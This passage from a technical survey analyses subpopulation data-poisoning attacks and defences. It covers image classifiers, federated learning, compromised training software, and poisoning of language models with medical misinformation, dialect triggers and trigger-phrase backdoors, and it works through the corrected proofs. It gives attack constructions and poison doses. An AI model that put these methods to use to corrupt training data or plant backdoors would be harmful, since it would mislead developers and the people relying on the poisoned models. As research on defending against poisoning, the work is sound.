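With correct validation labels, the random group was almost unharmed, while the two small manufacturers lost 13 to 17 points. With corrupted validation labels, detection fell by about 9 points in all three random groups, so the damage was not limited to the group with wrong labels. This is good evidence that separability matters, because the data and the model were the same throughout.

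A group can be corrupted even when it makes up a small share of the data, as Fujifilm was. It accounts for only 2.7% of the images, but that still means about 3,000 for training, roughly ten times as many as in the small groups that resisted Gupta and colleagues' attack. A group's vulnerability may depend on whether the model has enough examples to learn a separate rule for it. The fall in detection overstates the total damage, because false alarms on Fujifilm images also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%. The overall error rate in the group therefore rose by only about 5 points.

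For Hologic, the result depended almost entirely on the validation labels. The wrong training labels lowered the model's scores for dense tissue, but when the threshold was chosen with correct validation labels, it fell too, which undid most of the damage. The lower threshold also raised false alarms on GE images from 17.0% to 22.8%. With corrupted validation labels, the threshold did not adjust, and the model missed almost half of the dense Hologic cases. A large group may therefore be far more vulnerable to an attacker who can also corrupt the validation data, as Kulkarni and colleagues' attacker did.

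How easily a model can tell groups apart seems to matter even without training. *BiasICL* (2025) found that vision-language models picked up a link between a demographic group and a diagnosis from examples in the prompt. The link was weaker for chest X-rays than for photographs of skin, and the proposed reason is that the models were worse at recognising the patient's group from an X-ray. If so, models may become more likely to pick up such links as they get better at recognising groups.

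### Difficulty of single inputs

To predict which single images are easy to attack, Xu and colleagues used a training score, which measures how often clean networks classify the image correctly during training. The finished model's confidence is simpler to obtain but was useless for this. In one test, they tried to get planes misclassified as birds, using two sets of images that the finished model classified with over 99% average confidence. The attack succeeded 46.8% of the time on images with a high training score and 90.5% of the time on those with a lower one. Similarly, Rose and colleagues found that the clean model's loss on a group is a poor predictor of how hard the group is to attack.

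The training score is the same for every wrong label, but some labels are easier to induce than others. For ships, the average success rate ranged from 67% to 93% depending on the class the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how far the clean model's parameters w have to move before it gives the target image x the attacker's label:

δ = the smallest step η > 0 for which the model with parameters w − ηg gives x that label

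Here g is the gradient of the loss on x with the attacker's label. Like the loss difference, δ measures how different the corrupted model has to be from the clean one, but it ignores the effect on other inputs. A second measure, τ, accounts for the clean data by estimating a minimum share of poison needed to reach the altered parameters. Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest wrong labels for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each measure ranked the two labels correctly in eight classes, but the values varied so much between images that neither measure is reliable for a single image.

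The training score also worked on a different network, VGG-13. In one test, the attack succeeded on all of the low-scoring images and only 9.4% of the high-scoring ones. The score was unreliable on TinyImageNet, where one attack succeeded on 25% of the images with the lowest scores, 84% of those with middle scores and 66% of those with the highest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. They say that with so few training images per class, the networks' predictions fluctuate too much to be informative.

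Where the score does work, extra poison doesn't fully make up for a hard target. In a test on ten easy and ten hard CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on the easy images when poison made up 0.1% of the training data. On the hard images, it succeeded 64% of the time with 1% poison and 73% with 5%.

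## Attacks on groups in federated learning, training software and language models

In the attacks described so far, the attacker adds or relabels points in a dataset that one developer holds. Other attackers operate on the network between a server and the devices that train its model, supply the training software, or publish text that a developer later collects from the web. Researchers have used all of these positions to damage a chosen part of a model's performance, though that part isn't always a group in the sense used above.

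### Blocking the clients that hold a group's data

In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random sample of clients. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data and returns an update, and the server adds the average update to the model.

Most attackers in federated learning control some of the clients and poison their data or alter their updates. *GShield* (2025) uses the term "semi-targeted" for attacks that make the model mistake one class for another, which are similar to subpopulation attacks.

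*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can harm a population without false data, by stopping honest clients' updates from reaching the server. If only a few clients hold data about the population, the model performs worse on it. An attacker could use this to censor a word prediction model in a country's minority language.

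The attacker first has to find the right clients. Encryption hides the updates but not who takes part, and the attacker can receive each new version of the model by joining as an ordinary client. Let f_t be the model after round t, and ℓ(f_t) its loss on the attacker's own examples of the population. Each client then gets a score:

Score of client j = average of ℓ(f_{t−1}) − ℓ(f_t) over the rounds in which j took part

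The attacker learns little from a single round, because helpful and unhelpful clients share the credit for it. Over many rounds, the clients that hold the population's data tend to score higher. In the experiments with encryption, the attacker watched for 30 rounds before blocking the highest-scoring clients.

In one test by Severi and colleagues, 60 clients trained a model to sort encyclopedia articles into 14 categories, and 15 of them held articles from the target category. The attacker blocked five clients. In the poisoning runs, five malicious clients also sent enlarged updates trained on mislabelled articles. The researchers attacked three categories one at a time over encrypted traffic, and the table shows the final accuracy on each.

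| Condition | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54% | 87% | 60% |
| Blocking | 12% | 22% | 12% |
| Blocking, with upsampling | 84% | 97% | 94% |
| Blocking and poisoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocking and poisoning, with clipping | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocking and poisoning, with upsampling | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Blocking and poisoning, with both defences | 79% | 95% | 76% |

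Blocking alone was very selective. In the attack on category 1, accuracy on the full test set fell from 96% to 92%. The category makes up a fourteenth of the test set, so its 65-point loss accounts for about 4.6 points, which is the whole drop after rounding. In the 2021 label-flipping experiments, by contrast, most of the lost accuracy was outside the targeted group. But the blocking attack's 4-point drop is easier to notice, because a whole category is a large group.

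Severi and colleagues suggest that blocking a third of the relevant clients does so much harm because, on complex data, the model forgets the category during rounds that include none of them. The server picks ten clients per round, so about 4% of rounds would normally include none of the 15 that hold the category. If the attacker blocks five of them, that rises to about 14%. Blocking five clients at random had no such effect. In a shorter run, it took accuracy on category 0 from 53% to 54%, compared with 6% when the attacker chose the clients.

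The attack depends on identifying the clients that hold the target data, which was harder on handwritten digits. After 30 rounds of encrypted traffic, the attacker had identified only about 5 of the 15 clients that held the target digit. Blocking the 15 highest-scoring clients lowered accuracy on that digit from 80% to 71%. An attacker who knew all 15 target clients from the start could reduce it to zero.

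### Giving those clients more weight

In Severi and colleagues' upsampling defence, the server scores the clients on its own examples of the population, as the attacker does, and then doubles the chance of selecting those that help most. Clipping, an existing defence, limits the size of any single update. On the encyclopedia articles, neither defence alone worked against an attack that combined blocking and poisoning, but using both defences did.

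Upsampling often raised accuracy above the level without an attack. The model had probably learned too little about these categories before, since only a quarter of the clients held them. Some of the gain therefore comes from better training rather than from undoing the attack. Comparing the results with those of an unattacked, upsampled model would separate the two effects.

The defence was much weaker when few clients held the population and the attacker could read their updates. In a test with 9 such clients out of 100, blocking and poisoning cut accuracy on the digit 1 from 92% to zero, and both defences together restored it only to 30%. The server also has to know which population to protect. Some systems hide individual updates from the server for privacy, which makes it harder for the server to find the helpful clients.

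The target population was a whole class in every test, although Severi and colleagues say the idea could extend to parts of a class. The method might work well against some natural groups, such as speakers of a minority language, because their data would be on their own phones.

*PFAttack* (2024) directly targets protected groups by having a malicious client fine-tune the shared model to fit some groups better than others. The client's update changes the model only slightly, so a filter for unusual updates is less likely to reject it. *Partner in Crime* (2024) strengthens label flipping against a single class and reports almost the same overall accuracy as with plain flipping. The added strength is therefore hard to notice, although plain flipping may itself be noticeable.

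### Compromised training software

*(A)iSpy* tested its compromised training software by dividing each image dataset into 40 clusters, choosing one, and measuring how often the trained model gave images in that cluster the attacker's label. The rate was 97% to 100% on CIFAR-10, about 99% on CIFAR-100 and 95% to 97.5% on ImageNet, while accuracy on other images barely changed.

These rates are far higher than those from adding mislabelled points because the software can relabel every member of the cluster. It changed the labels only in the last two passes over the data, but that was enough to overwrite what the model had learned. The stored dataset stays correct throughout, so a developer who inspects it will find nothing wrong.

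The success rate is higher than the target damage, because a clean model also makes mistakes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy outside the cluster was about 77%. If the clean model was equally accurate inside it, the attack raised the error there by about 75 percentage points. The clusters can also be much broader than a group such as green cars. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an average cluster contains as many images as 25 classes.

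### Medical misinformation in training text

With language models, the attacker usually has less control and can only publish text in the hope that developers collect it. Alber and colleagues simulated this for medical topics in a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. They implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to a US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The dataset was the Pile, a large public collection of text, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team worked.

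The smallest dose was 0.001% of the training data. For vaccines, this meant replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) with 2,000 false articles. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as saying that the articles cost $5 to generate and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. Both the dose and the effect are small compared with those of the attacks that caused 30-point or 60-point losses in image classifiers.

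Alber and colleagues measured harm through a blinded clinical review of passages that the models generated. They also tested the models on the most popular open-source medical benchmarks, which did not reveal the poisoning. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores can't serve as the main sign that a model is safe. It adds that for systems that retrieve documents, malicious instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

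Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. The check works with any model, runs on consumer hardware and doesn't require knowing which topic the attacker chose. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of harmful outputs.

Sensitivity doesn't measure false alarms, which matter when harmful answers are rare. If 1% of 10,000 answers were harmful and the screen also flagged 10% of the harmless ones, it would catch 92 harmful answers and flag 990 harmless ones. Such a screen can also check only claims about relationships that the graph covers.

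### Is a topic a subpopulation?

In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) say an attack has an "identity trigger" if the attacker leaves the test input unchanged. They call a condition on meaning that selects what to poison, such as "discusses political issues", a "meta-function". An attack with both has the same structure as a subpopulation attack, with the condition acting as the filter function.

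The vaccine attack fits this description because it affects ordinary, unaltered questions about vaccines while performance elsewhere appears normal. But the formulas for target and collateral damage require a rule that assigns every input to either the group or the rest, and a topic has no clear boundary. For example, a question about travelling to a country with yellow fever may or may not count as a vaccine question. The formulas also require each answer to be either right or wrong, but a paragraph of medical advice can be partly right and still dangerous.

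An unchanged benchmark score also does not measure collateral damage, because the benchmark questions are not a random sample of everything outside the topic, and some may fall inside it.

The idea of subpopulation poisoning fits better when test questions already have subject labels. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), poisoning 1% of a safeguard's training data made it wrongly flag 77.8% of questions on five chosen subjects and 4.7% of questions on other subjects.

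Poisoning that targets a dialect also closely resembles a subpopulation attack. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) measured the toxicity of two small Llama models' replies to African American English and Standard American English. With 5% of the data poisoned, the toxicity score for African American English rose from 0.6 to 23.8 in the smaller model and from 5.3 to 35.1 in the larger one. Replies to Standard American English were largely unaffected. The paper calls this a backdoor with the dialect as its trigger, but people who write in the dialect supply the trigger themselves, as the owner of a green car does when the trigger is green paint. The paper also suggests that larger models are more vulnerable, though two models are weak evidence for this.

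### Measuring damage to a topic

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested how far training on false statements affects a model beyond the facts they concern. They continued training Qwen3.5-9B, a language model, on false statements about the spleen, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 8.0 points. A copy trained on matching true statements lost only 0.2 points less. For false statements about capital cities, the loss was 4.4 points and the difference between the two copies was 0.3. Most of the loss therefore came from further training rather than from the falsehoods, which a comparison with the original model alone would not have shown.

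Accuracy in some subjects changed more than the averages. In college medicine, it fell by 9.2 points after the spleen training and by 0.6 points after the capitals training. On a set of questions about global facts, it fell by 2.0 and 12.0 points, respectively. The damage therefore seems to be concentrated in subjects close to the training topic. However, these figures compare the poisoned models with the original model, so part of the pattern could come from training on the topic, whether or not the training data was false.

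The damage to the targeted topic also depends on how it is measured. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four listed cities, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after training on true statements. Accuracy fell by more, 3.3 to 26.4 points, because many of the new errors were other wrong cities.

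Their second experiment used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that more than 180 people had been arrested for arson in New South Wales. Police said 183 people had faced legal action, only 24 of whom had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on 100 passages from such posts, mixed into other text, then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

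The claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of the models' 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts that produced the claim did not mention arson. Seven of the 15 answers repeated the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight. The count ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers across training runs, and the results cover only one false story.

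### How to count the dose

The 0.001% in the vaccine experiment is the poison's share of the whole dataset, or roughly αγ, while α counts poison per clean member of the group. The same 0.001% would mean an α of 0.1 if text about vaccines made up 0.01% of the data, but an α of 1 if it made up only 0.001%.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* argues for a third measure, the absolute number of poisoned documents. The attack made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked with 250 documents at every model size, although these made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A hundred documents were too few. The attack was about equally effective when the researchers trained the two smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of text.

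This result is for triggers, not natural groups, and the difference affects the dose. A trigger phrase is rare or absent in clean text, so more clean text adds almost nothing that contradicts the poison, and α is hardly meaningful because its denominator is close to zero. With a natural group, doubling the dataset also doubles the number of correct examples, such as correctly labelled green cars or true statements about vaccines.

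Suya and colleagues' lower bound supports the same conclusion, because it grows with the corrupted model's extra loss on the clean data. A backdoored model can fit the clean data almost perfectly, so this extra loss can stay near zero however large the dataset is. A model that fails on a natural group gets that group's clean examples wrong, so its extra loss grows with the number of those examples. The bound assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which language models don't reach, so it is only a guide here.

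The backdoor paper's fine-tuning experiments trained a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse those without one. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack, but the extra examples were harmless requests. The number of clean harmful requests, which most resemble the poison, always equalled the number of poisoned ones. The experiments therefore show that adding unrelated clean data hardly weakens the attack, but they did not test whether adding more clean harmful requests would.

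In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, 1,000 false statements per country were enough to change the direct answers of models with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, although all of these models had presumably been trained on the correct capitals many times. This may not mean that the absolute number of poisoned examples is what matters for natural topics too, because the false statements were added after the original training, and the most recent training data may have more influence on a model. In the backdoor experiments, further training on clean text also slowly weakened the attack, so when the poisoned data is added can matter as well as how much is added.

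Researchers could test which measure matters by keeping the number of poisoned documents about a topic fixed and adding clean text, about the same topic in one run and about other topics in another. If only the absolute number of poisoned documents matters, neither addition should weaken the attack. If the dose per group member matters, only the added text about the same topic should weaken it. If the poisoned share of the whole dataset matters, both additions should weaken it.

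## The proof that group-by-group learners cannot be defended

When an attacker adds mislabelled members of a group to the training data, the wrong labels can outweigh the correct ones already there. Jagielski and colleagues proved that if a learner assigns each group's label based on that group's own training labels, a small number of added points can always corrupt at least one group. Their proof contains two mistakes, both easy to repair. It is harder to determine how closely real models resemble the learners the proof covers.

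### The model

The data come from k non-overlapping groups, and a known function C(x) gives the group of an input x. Group i makes up a share γ_i of the data. Each of its members has a positive label with probability p_i and a negative one otherwise. Within a group, the input doesn't help predict the label, so a classifier can do no better than choose one label for the whole group.

A learner in this model receives n training examples and the function C, and returns a label f(i) for each group. Jagielski and colleagues call a learner locally dependent if f(i) depends only on the labels of the training points in group i. Their theorem also requires the learner to make as few errors on the training data as possible. The only rule that meets both conditions is to give each group its majority label.

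Local dependence alone does not make a learner vulnerable to poisoning. A learner that always predicts "positive" is locally dependent, because its predictions don't depend on any labels, and poisoning cannot change them.

The defender has one advantage in this model, because the learner knows each group's exact boundaries. The model is also much simpler than real data, where groups can overlap. A photograph of a green car at dusk belongs to the green cars and to the pictures taken at dusk, and a real network may treat it as a member of both.

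### The theorem

For any training set D with n points, the theorem promises a poisoned set D_p of at most n/k points such that, for every learner of this kind:

Pr[A(D ∪ D_p) = A(D)] < 1/2

In other words, the poison probably changes the classifier. The proof constructs the attack:

1. Count the training points in each group and pick the group with the fewest. Since k groups share n points, the smallest has at most n/k.
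2. Copy every point in that group, reverse the labels of the copies and add them to the training set.
3. The learner looks only at labels within the group, so correct labels elsewhere can't help it. The added labels change its decision.

The other groups receive no new points, so their labels stay the same and the attack causes no collateral damage. With 100 groups, the poison is at most 1% of the clean training set.

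The attacker can use the same construction on any group. It takes about one poisoned point per clean member, so the smallest group requires the fewest poisoned points.

When groups differ widely in size, n/k greatly overstates the number of poisoned points needed. The second part of the theorem therefore uses γ, the smallest group's share of the data. That group has γn training points on average and rarely more than twice as many, so about 2γn poisoned points should be enough. In an example from Jagielski and colleagues with 1,000 training points, five groups and a smallest share of 1%, the first bound is 200 poisoned points and the second is 20.

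### Groups with mixed labels

Reversing every label uses more points than necessary if the group's labels are already mixed. Suppose a group has 30 positive and 10 negative training labels. Copying all 40 points with reversed labels adds 30 negatives and 10 positives. An attacker who adds only negatives needs 21, which makes 31 negatives against 30 positives.

In general, a group with a majority labels and b minority labels flips after a − b + 1 added points. If q is the majority's share of a group of m points:

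Points needed = (2q − 1)m + 1

For the group above, this is a poisoning rate α of 0.525, about half of what a group with uniform labels requires.

The damage shrinks in the same proportion. In this mixed group, 21 poisoned examples cause a target damage of 50 percentage points, while 41 cause a damage of 100 in a group of 40 with uniform labels. The attacker needs about 0.4 poisoned examples per percentage point of damage in both groups, so mixed groups suit an attacker who has few poisoned examples but don't increase the damage each one does.

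### Two mistakes in the proof

Adding a copy of a group with its labels reversed produces a tie, not a majority for the wrong label. In the example, the group then has 30 + 10 positives and 10 + 30 negatives. A learner that breaks ties at random keeps its original answer with probability exactly 1/2, and one that breaks ties in favour of "positive" always keeps it, so neither satisfies the theorem.

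The proof does not account for this because its argument by contradiction starts from the wrong assumption. Proving that a probability is below 1/2 requires ruling out values of 1/2 or more. Jagielski and colleagues rule out only values above 1/2, so a tie at exactly 1/2 remains possible.

One extra point breaks the tie. An attacker needs m + 1 points to flip the majority in a group of m points that all share a label. If even one point in the group has a different label, fewer than m points are enough, provided the attacker gives them all the same label. The corrected theorem should therefore allow the attacker n/k + 1 points instead of n/k. The extra point also reduces the probability that the learner keeps its answer to zero, because a majority vote without a tie involves no chance.

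The other mistake concerns how often the smallest group exceeds twice its expected size. Jagielski and colleagues use a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random events strays above its mean μ. The usual form is:

Pr[X > (1 + δ)μ] < exp(−δ²μ / (2 + δ))

Their May 2021 preprint has 2δ in the denominator where the standard bound has 2 + δ, apparently because a plus sign was dropped. With δ = 1 and μ = γn, the preprint's version gives a failure probability of exp(−γn/2), while the standard bound gives exp(−γn/3). In their example, where γn = 10, using the standard bound lowers the guaranteed chance of success from 99.3% to 96.4%.

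Both figures are lower limits, and the true probability is higher. A group with a 1% share has about a 99.85% chance of getting at most 20 of 1,000 training points. If the group has uniform labels and the attacker must save one of the 20 poisoned points to break a tie, the chance is 99.7%. The published figure of 99.3% therefore holds as a lower limit, although the argument for it isn't valid.

The printed bound is false for larger samples. With γ = 0.01 and 3,000 training points, the true probability of exceeding 2γn is slightly greater than exp(−γn/2). Both values are already below one in a million at that size, so the error has no practical effect.

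### Two worlds with the same data

The theorem applies to a learner that follows the majority. Using a different rule, such as ignoring a group's majority when it looks suspicious, fails because poisoned data can look exactly like honest data.

Suppose a group in the training set has 40 positive labels and 41 negative ones. Its honest members might all be positive, in which case an attacker planted the 41 negatives. Or they might all be negative, in which case the 40 positives came from an attacker or careless annotators. The inputs are ordinary members of the group in both cases, and the rest of the dataset is the same, so the data can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

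An algorithm that sees only the data has to treat the two worlds alike. Let r be the probability that it labels the group negative:

Error in the first world = r
Error in the second world = 1 − r

The errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A rule that follows the majority is wrong in the first world, and a rule that overrides it is wrong in the second, where it harms a group whose data were mostly correct. Honest groups that differ from everyone around them are the most likely to be harmed. For example, a lender's records might contain a small group of people who repay reliably although similar people tend to default, and a defence that discards surprising local patterns would discard this correct one.

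This argument does not assume local dependence, because an algorithm that uses data from every other group still receives the same dataset in both worlds. It does assume that both worlds are possible given what the developer knows. If a group's label follows from a rule that also governs other groups, the developer can use those groups to judge which world is more plausible.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* quantifies how much such a rule can help against an attacker who can replace a share η of the training data and wants the learner to misclassify one particular test input. If some rule in the learner's class labels all honest data correctly, the smallest achievable error is proportional to η times the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way.

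If k groups can have any combination of labels, the VC dimension is k. The error becomes large once η approaches 1/k, which agrees with the theorem's n/k points. But if a simple rule from a class with VC dimension 5 determined the labels of 1,000 groups, the same poison would do about 1/200 as much damage. This benefit requires the rule to be right about every group. If no rule in the class fits the honest data perfectly, an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best rule.

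*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes a similar limit for learning in general. If a learner needs at least N clean examples to predict an input correctly, it can tolerate only about n/N poisoned examples in a training set of size n. With k equally common groups whose labels are unrelated, a learner needs around k examples before it is likely to have seen one from the right group, so the limit is again about n/k. On this view, reducing the amount of data a learner needs makes it harder to poison, but this is most difficult for a group whose labels can't be inferred from those of other groups.

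A learner could also decline to label a group whose training labels are nearly balanced. It would make fewer mistakes, but an attacker could then stop it from answering for that group, using slightly less poison than changing the label would take. Dmitriev et al. study a related problem in *Robust Mixture Learning When Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, where an algorithm must locate the centre of each group in data with more outliers than some groups have members. To be sure of including every real group, the algorithm has to return more centres than there are groups.

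### Why accuracy on rare groups requires trust

Developers might accept some errors on unusual groups in exchange for protection. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a way to calculate how much accuracy they would lose. Jagielski and colleagues' mixture model is a simplified version of Feldman's, which he designed to explain why accurate models fit nearly all their training labels, including wrong ones.

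Feldman starts from the observation that many datasets have a long tail, with a few common groups and a great many rare ones. A dataset of bird photographs, for instance, may contain only one example of some combinations of species, angle and setting. If a model can't work out that example's label from the other examples, it has to memorise the label to do well on new examples from the same group.

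Feldman measures memorisation by training with and without the example:

mem(i) = Pr[model trained on all the data gives x_i the label y_i] − Pr[model trained without example i gives x_i the label y_i]

A value near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because it saw it.

Memorising a lone example helps if its group makes up about 1/n of the data, because new members are likely to turn up later. If the group is far rarer, they almost certainly won't. A single example isn't enough to tell which kind of group it came from, so to be accurate on the useful groups, a learner must also memorise the useless outliers.

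The main theorem puts a price on refusing. Call an example a singleton if no other training example comes from its group:

Expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average share of the data that a group makes up, given that it appeared exactly once in training:

τ = E[γ²(1 − γ)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[γ(1 − γ)ⁿ⁻¹]

The averages are over the possible group shares. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 groups and n = 50,000 training examples, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Each singleton that the model fails to fit lowers accuracy by at least 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, a model that only guesses the singletons' labels loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while the best possible error is about 15%.

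An attacker can exploit this trust. In the majority-vote model, an attacker needs two planted examples to control the prediction for a group with one honest example, and only one for a group with none. Feldman's case has about 8,500 groups with one honest example, but each makes up only about one input in 100,000, so corrupting one achieves very little. The danger is greater for groups that are rare in the training data but common where the model is used.

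Wrong labels reduce the benefit of memorising rare examples. Feldman accounts for this by multiplying the added error from not memorising by κ, the margin by which the observed label is more likely to be correct than any alternative. When few rare examples are poisoned, κ stays high and the learner should still memorise them. If attackers poisoned so many that the label on a singleton, the only example from its group, was as likely to be wrong as right, κ would be zero and ignoring singletons would not increase the error. In a group with many examples, the learner can infer the right label from the majority, and Feldman notes that memorising a wrong label there can do harm.

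*SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, draws the same conclusion about defences from a version of the two-worlds problem with a single data point. When data has a long tail, it reports, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups.

Differential privacy provides some evidence that models lose accuracy when they cannot memorise individual labels. This training method prevents such memorisation by limiting how much any one example can affect the model. In results that Feldman cites, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Private training also adds random noise, which may account for some of the loss.

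*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how well the theory describes ordinary datasets, because the proofs rely on special settings. Failing to memorise rare examples could also hurt a model more than Feldman's formula implies. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples help a model with new combinations of rare features, a benefit the formula leaves out because it treats each group separately.

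### Relabelling existing points

Gupta and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for an attacker who changes labels instead of adding points. For any group i with share γ_i, there is an attack that changes 2γ_i n labels and succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−9γ_i n/5).

The attack has to change more than half of the group's labels. Gupta and colleagues use the standard Chernoff bound with δ = 3 to show that the group is very unlikely to have more than 4γ_i n points, so half the group is very unlikely to be more than 2γ_i n points.

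The theorem's budget is an upper limit, and an attack usually needs far fewer changes. A group has only γ_i n members on average, so an attacker would usually run out of labels to change after using half the budget. If the group's labels are uniform, changing just over half of them is enough, which typically takes about γ_i n/2 changes. With 1,000 training points and a group expected to contain 1% of them, the theorem allows 20 changes, but ten succeed with a probability of about 99.7%.

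Here too, the attacker needs to change fewer labels when the labels are mixed. In the earlier example, changing 11 of the 30 positive labels is enough, because it leaves 19 positives and 21 negatives. The attacker has to choose points with the majority label. Changing 11 positives and all 10 negatives alters more than half of the labels, but the majority stays positive, with 29 positives and 11 negatives.

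Gupta and colleagues also try to relax the assumption that a learner treats everyone in a group identically. They call a learner δ-local if, for every training set and every training point x:

|Pr[f(x) = 1] − Pr[f(x′) = 1]| ≤ δ

Here x′ is a random new member of x's group, and this δ is unrelated to the one in the Chernoff bound. A small δ means that the model's answer on a training point is a good predictor of its answers on the rest of the group.

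They prove the theorem only for δ = 0, and expect the same reasoning to hold when δ is small. Contrary to what they say, setting δ = 0 doesn't quite recover Jagielski and colleagues' definition, because the new condition restricts the model's predictions but not which labels it learned them from. A learner that gives every input the majority label of the entire dataset satisfies the condition with δ = 0, but isn't locally dependent. The proof still holds because it also assumes that the learner minimises training errors, so the learner must give each group that group's majority label.

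The more serious difficulty is memorisation. Gupta and colleagues argue that larger models memorise more and therefore behave more locally. But suppose a network fits every training label in a poisoned group, so that it always outputs "positive" on the clean points and "negative" on the poisoned ones. For the network to be δ-local, its probability of outputting "positive" on a new member of the group must be within δ of both 1 and 0, which is possible only if δ is at least 1/2. A network that memorises everything is therefore far from δ-local on exactly the data that an attacker creates. It may still be vulnerable, but the proof for δ = 0 explains little about how.

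### Which learners decide group by group

Jagielski and colleagues, relying mainly on Feldman, list several kinds of learner as locally dependent. These include mixture models and nearest-neighbour methods, which label an input from the training points closest to it. Linear classifiers also qualify if they have very many features and the groups are nearly uncorrelated. Feldman argues, without proving it, that deep networks probably behave similarly, because their last hidden layer has properties of both nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers.

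A linear classifier with few features isn't local. In Gupta and colleagues' two-dimensional example, nearby clusters with correct labels held a logistic regression model's boundary in place, so the poisoned group's own labels didn't determine how the model classified it. This protects the group from poisoning, but it would also prevent the classifier from learning that a correctly labelled group differs from its neighbours.

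For neural networks, the only proof that Jagielski and colleagues cite covers certain wide, shallow networks whose training is stopped early. Li and colleagues set out in 2020 to show that such networks resist random labelling errors, and proved that they give each cluster a single label when the share of wrong labels is not too large. A majority vote works well as a defence while wrong labels are in the minority. It becomes a weakness only when an attacker's points outnumber the honest ones, which the proof does not cover.

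Evidence from larger networks is less direct. In 2020, Feldman and Zhang found pairs of closely related images in which memorising a rare training image helped the network classify a test image. That supports the idea that a label affects predictions on similar inputs, but not that predictions for a whole group change together. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the smallest groups barely lost accuracy even when most of their labels were wrong, so the networks evidently didn't treat them as separate groups.

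### Why no group fell to zero

If a network followed the majority within each group, a group with uniform labels would lose no accuracy at α = 0.5 and fall to 0% at α = 2. Jagielski and colleagues report that no group in their experiments fell to 0%, even at α = 2. They take this as a sign that the networks don't always make decisions for whole groups.

The networks might instead behave like nearest-neighbour methods. If the poisoned points are scattered evenly among the clean ones, the training point closest to a new member of the group is mislabelled with probability α/(1 + α). The table compares the resulting error rates with the damage measured on CIFAR-10, averaged over the worst five groups. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

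| α | Majority vote | Nearest neighbour | Vote of five nearest | Measured damage, all of VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 33 | 21 | 29.4 |
| 1 | tie | 50 | 50 | 61.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 67 | 79 | 62.7 |

The measured damage begins well before the poisoned points outnumber the clean ones, and it falls far short of total collapse. Both features fit the nearest-neighbour columns better than they fit the majority vote. The numbers match closely partly by luck, because the experimenters chose the five worst groups after seeing the results, and the clean model already made some errors on those groups.

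Mixed labels could produce a similar pattern. If 70% of a group's labels are positive, the majority vote flips at α = 0.4, and the model still gets 30% of the group right afterwards. Some of the CIFAR-10 clusters probably contained several classes.

They can't be the whole explanation, because groups with uniform labels also kept some accuracy. For example, the group of 5,541 online comments in Gupta and colleagues' experiments lost 79 points of accuracy at α = 2. All the comments had the same correct label, so a majority vote would have got every one wrong.

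Under other conditions, Suya and colleagues' optimised attack left a linear classifier with less than 1% accuracy on groups of census records, all with the same label. But the attacker could invent records and knew the victim's training data, so the result doesn't show that ordinary mislabelled members would have the same effect.

### Information from outside the training data

The two-worlds argument fails if the developer knows something that can tell the two worlds apart. Jagielski and colleagues limit their result to purely algorithmic defences, and suggest a diverse, carefully annotated validation set as a way around it. In their lecture notes, Severi and Oprea also recommend including human judgement in the process.

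Very few trusted labels may be enough for one group. If all honest members have the same label, a single trusted example reveals which world is real. If 75% of them share a label, the majority label among 11 randomly chosen trusted examples is correct about 97% of the time. The developer has to collect these examples for every group an attacker might choose, which requires knowing what the groups are.

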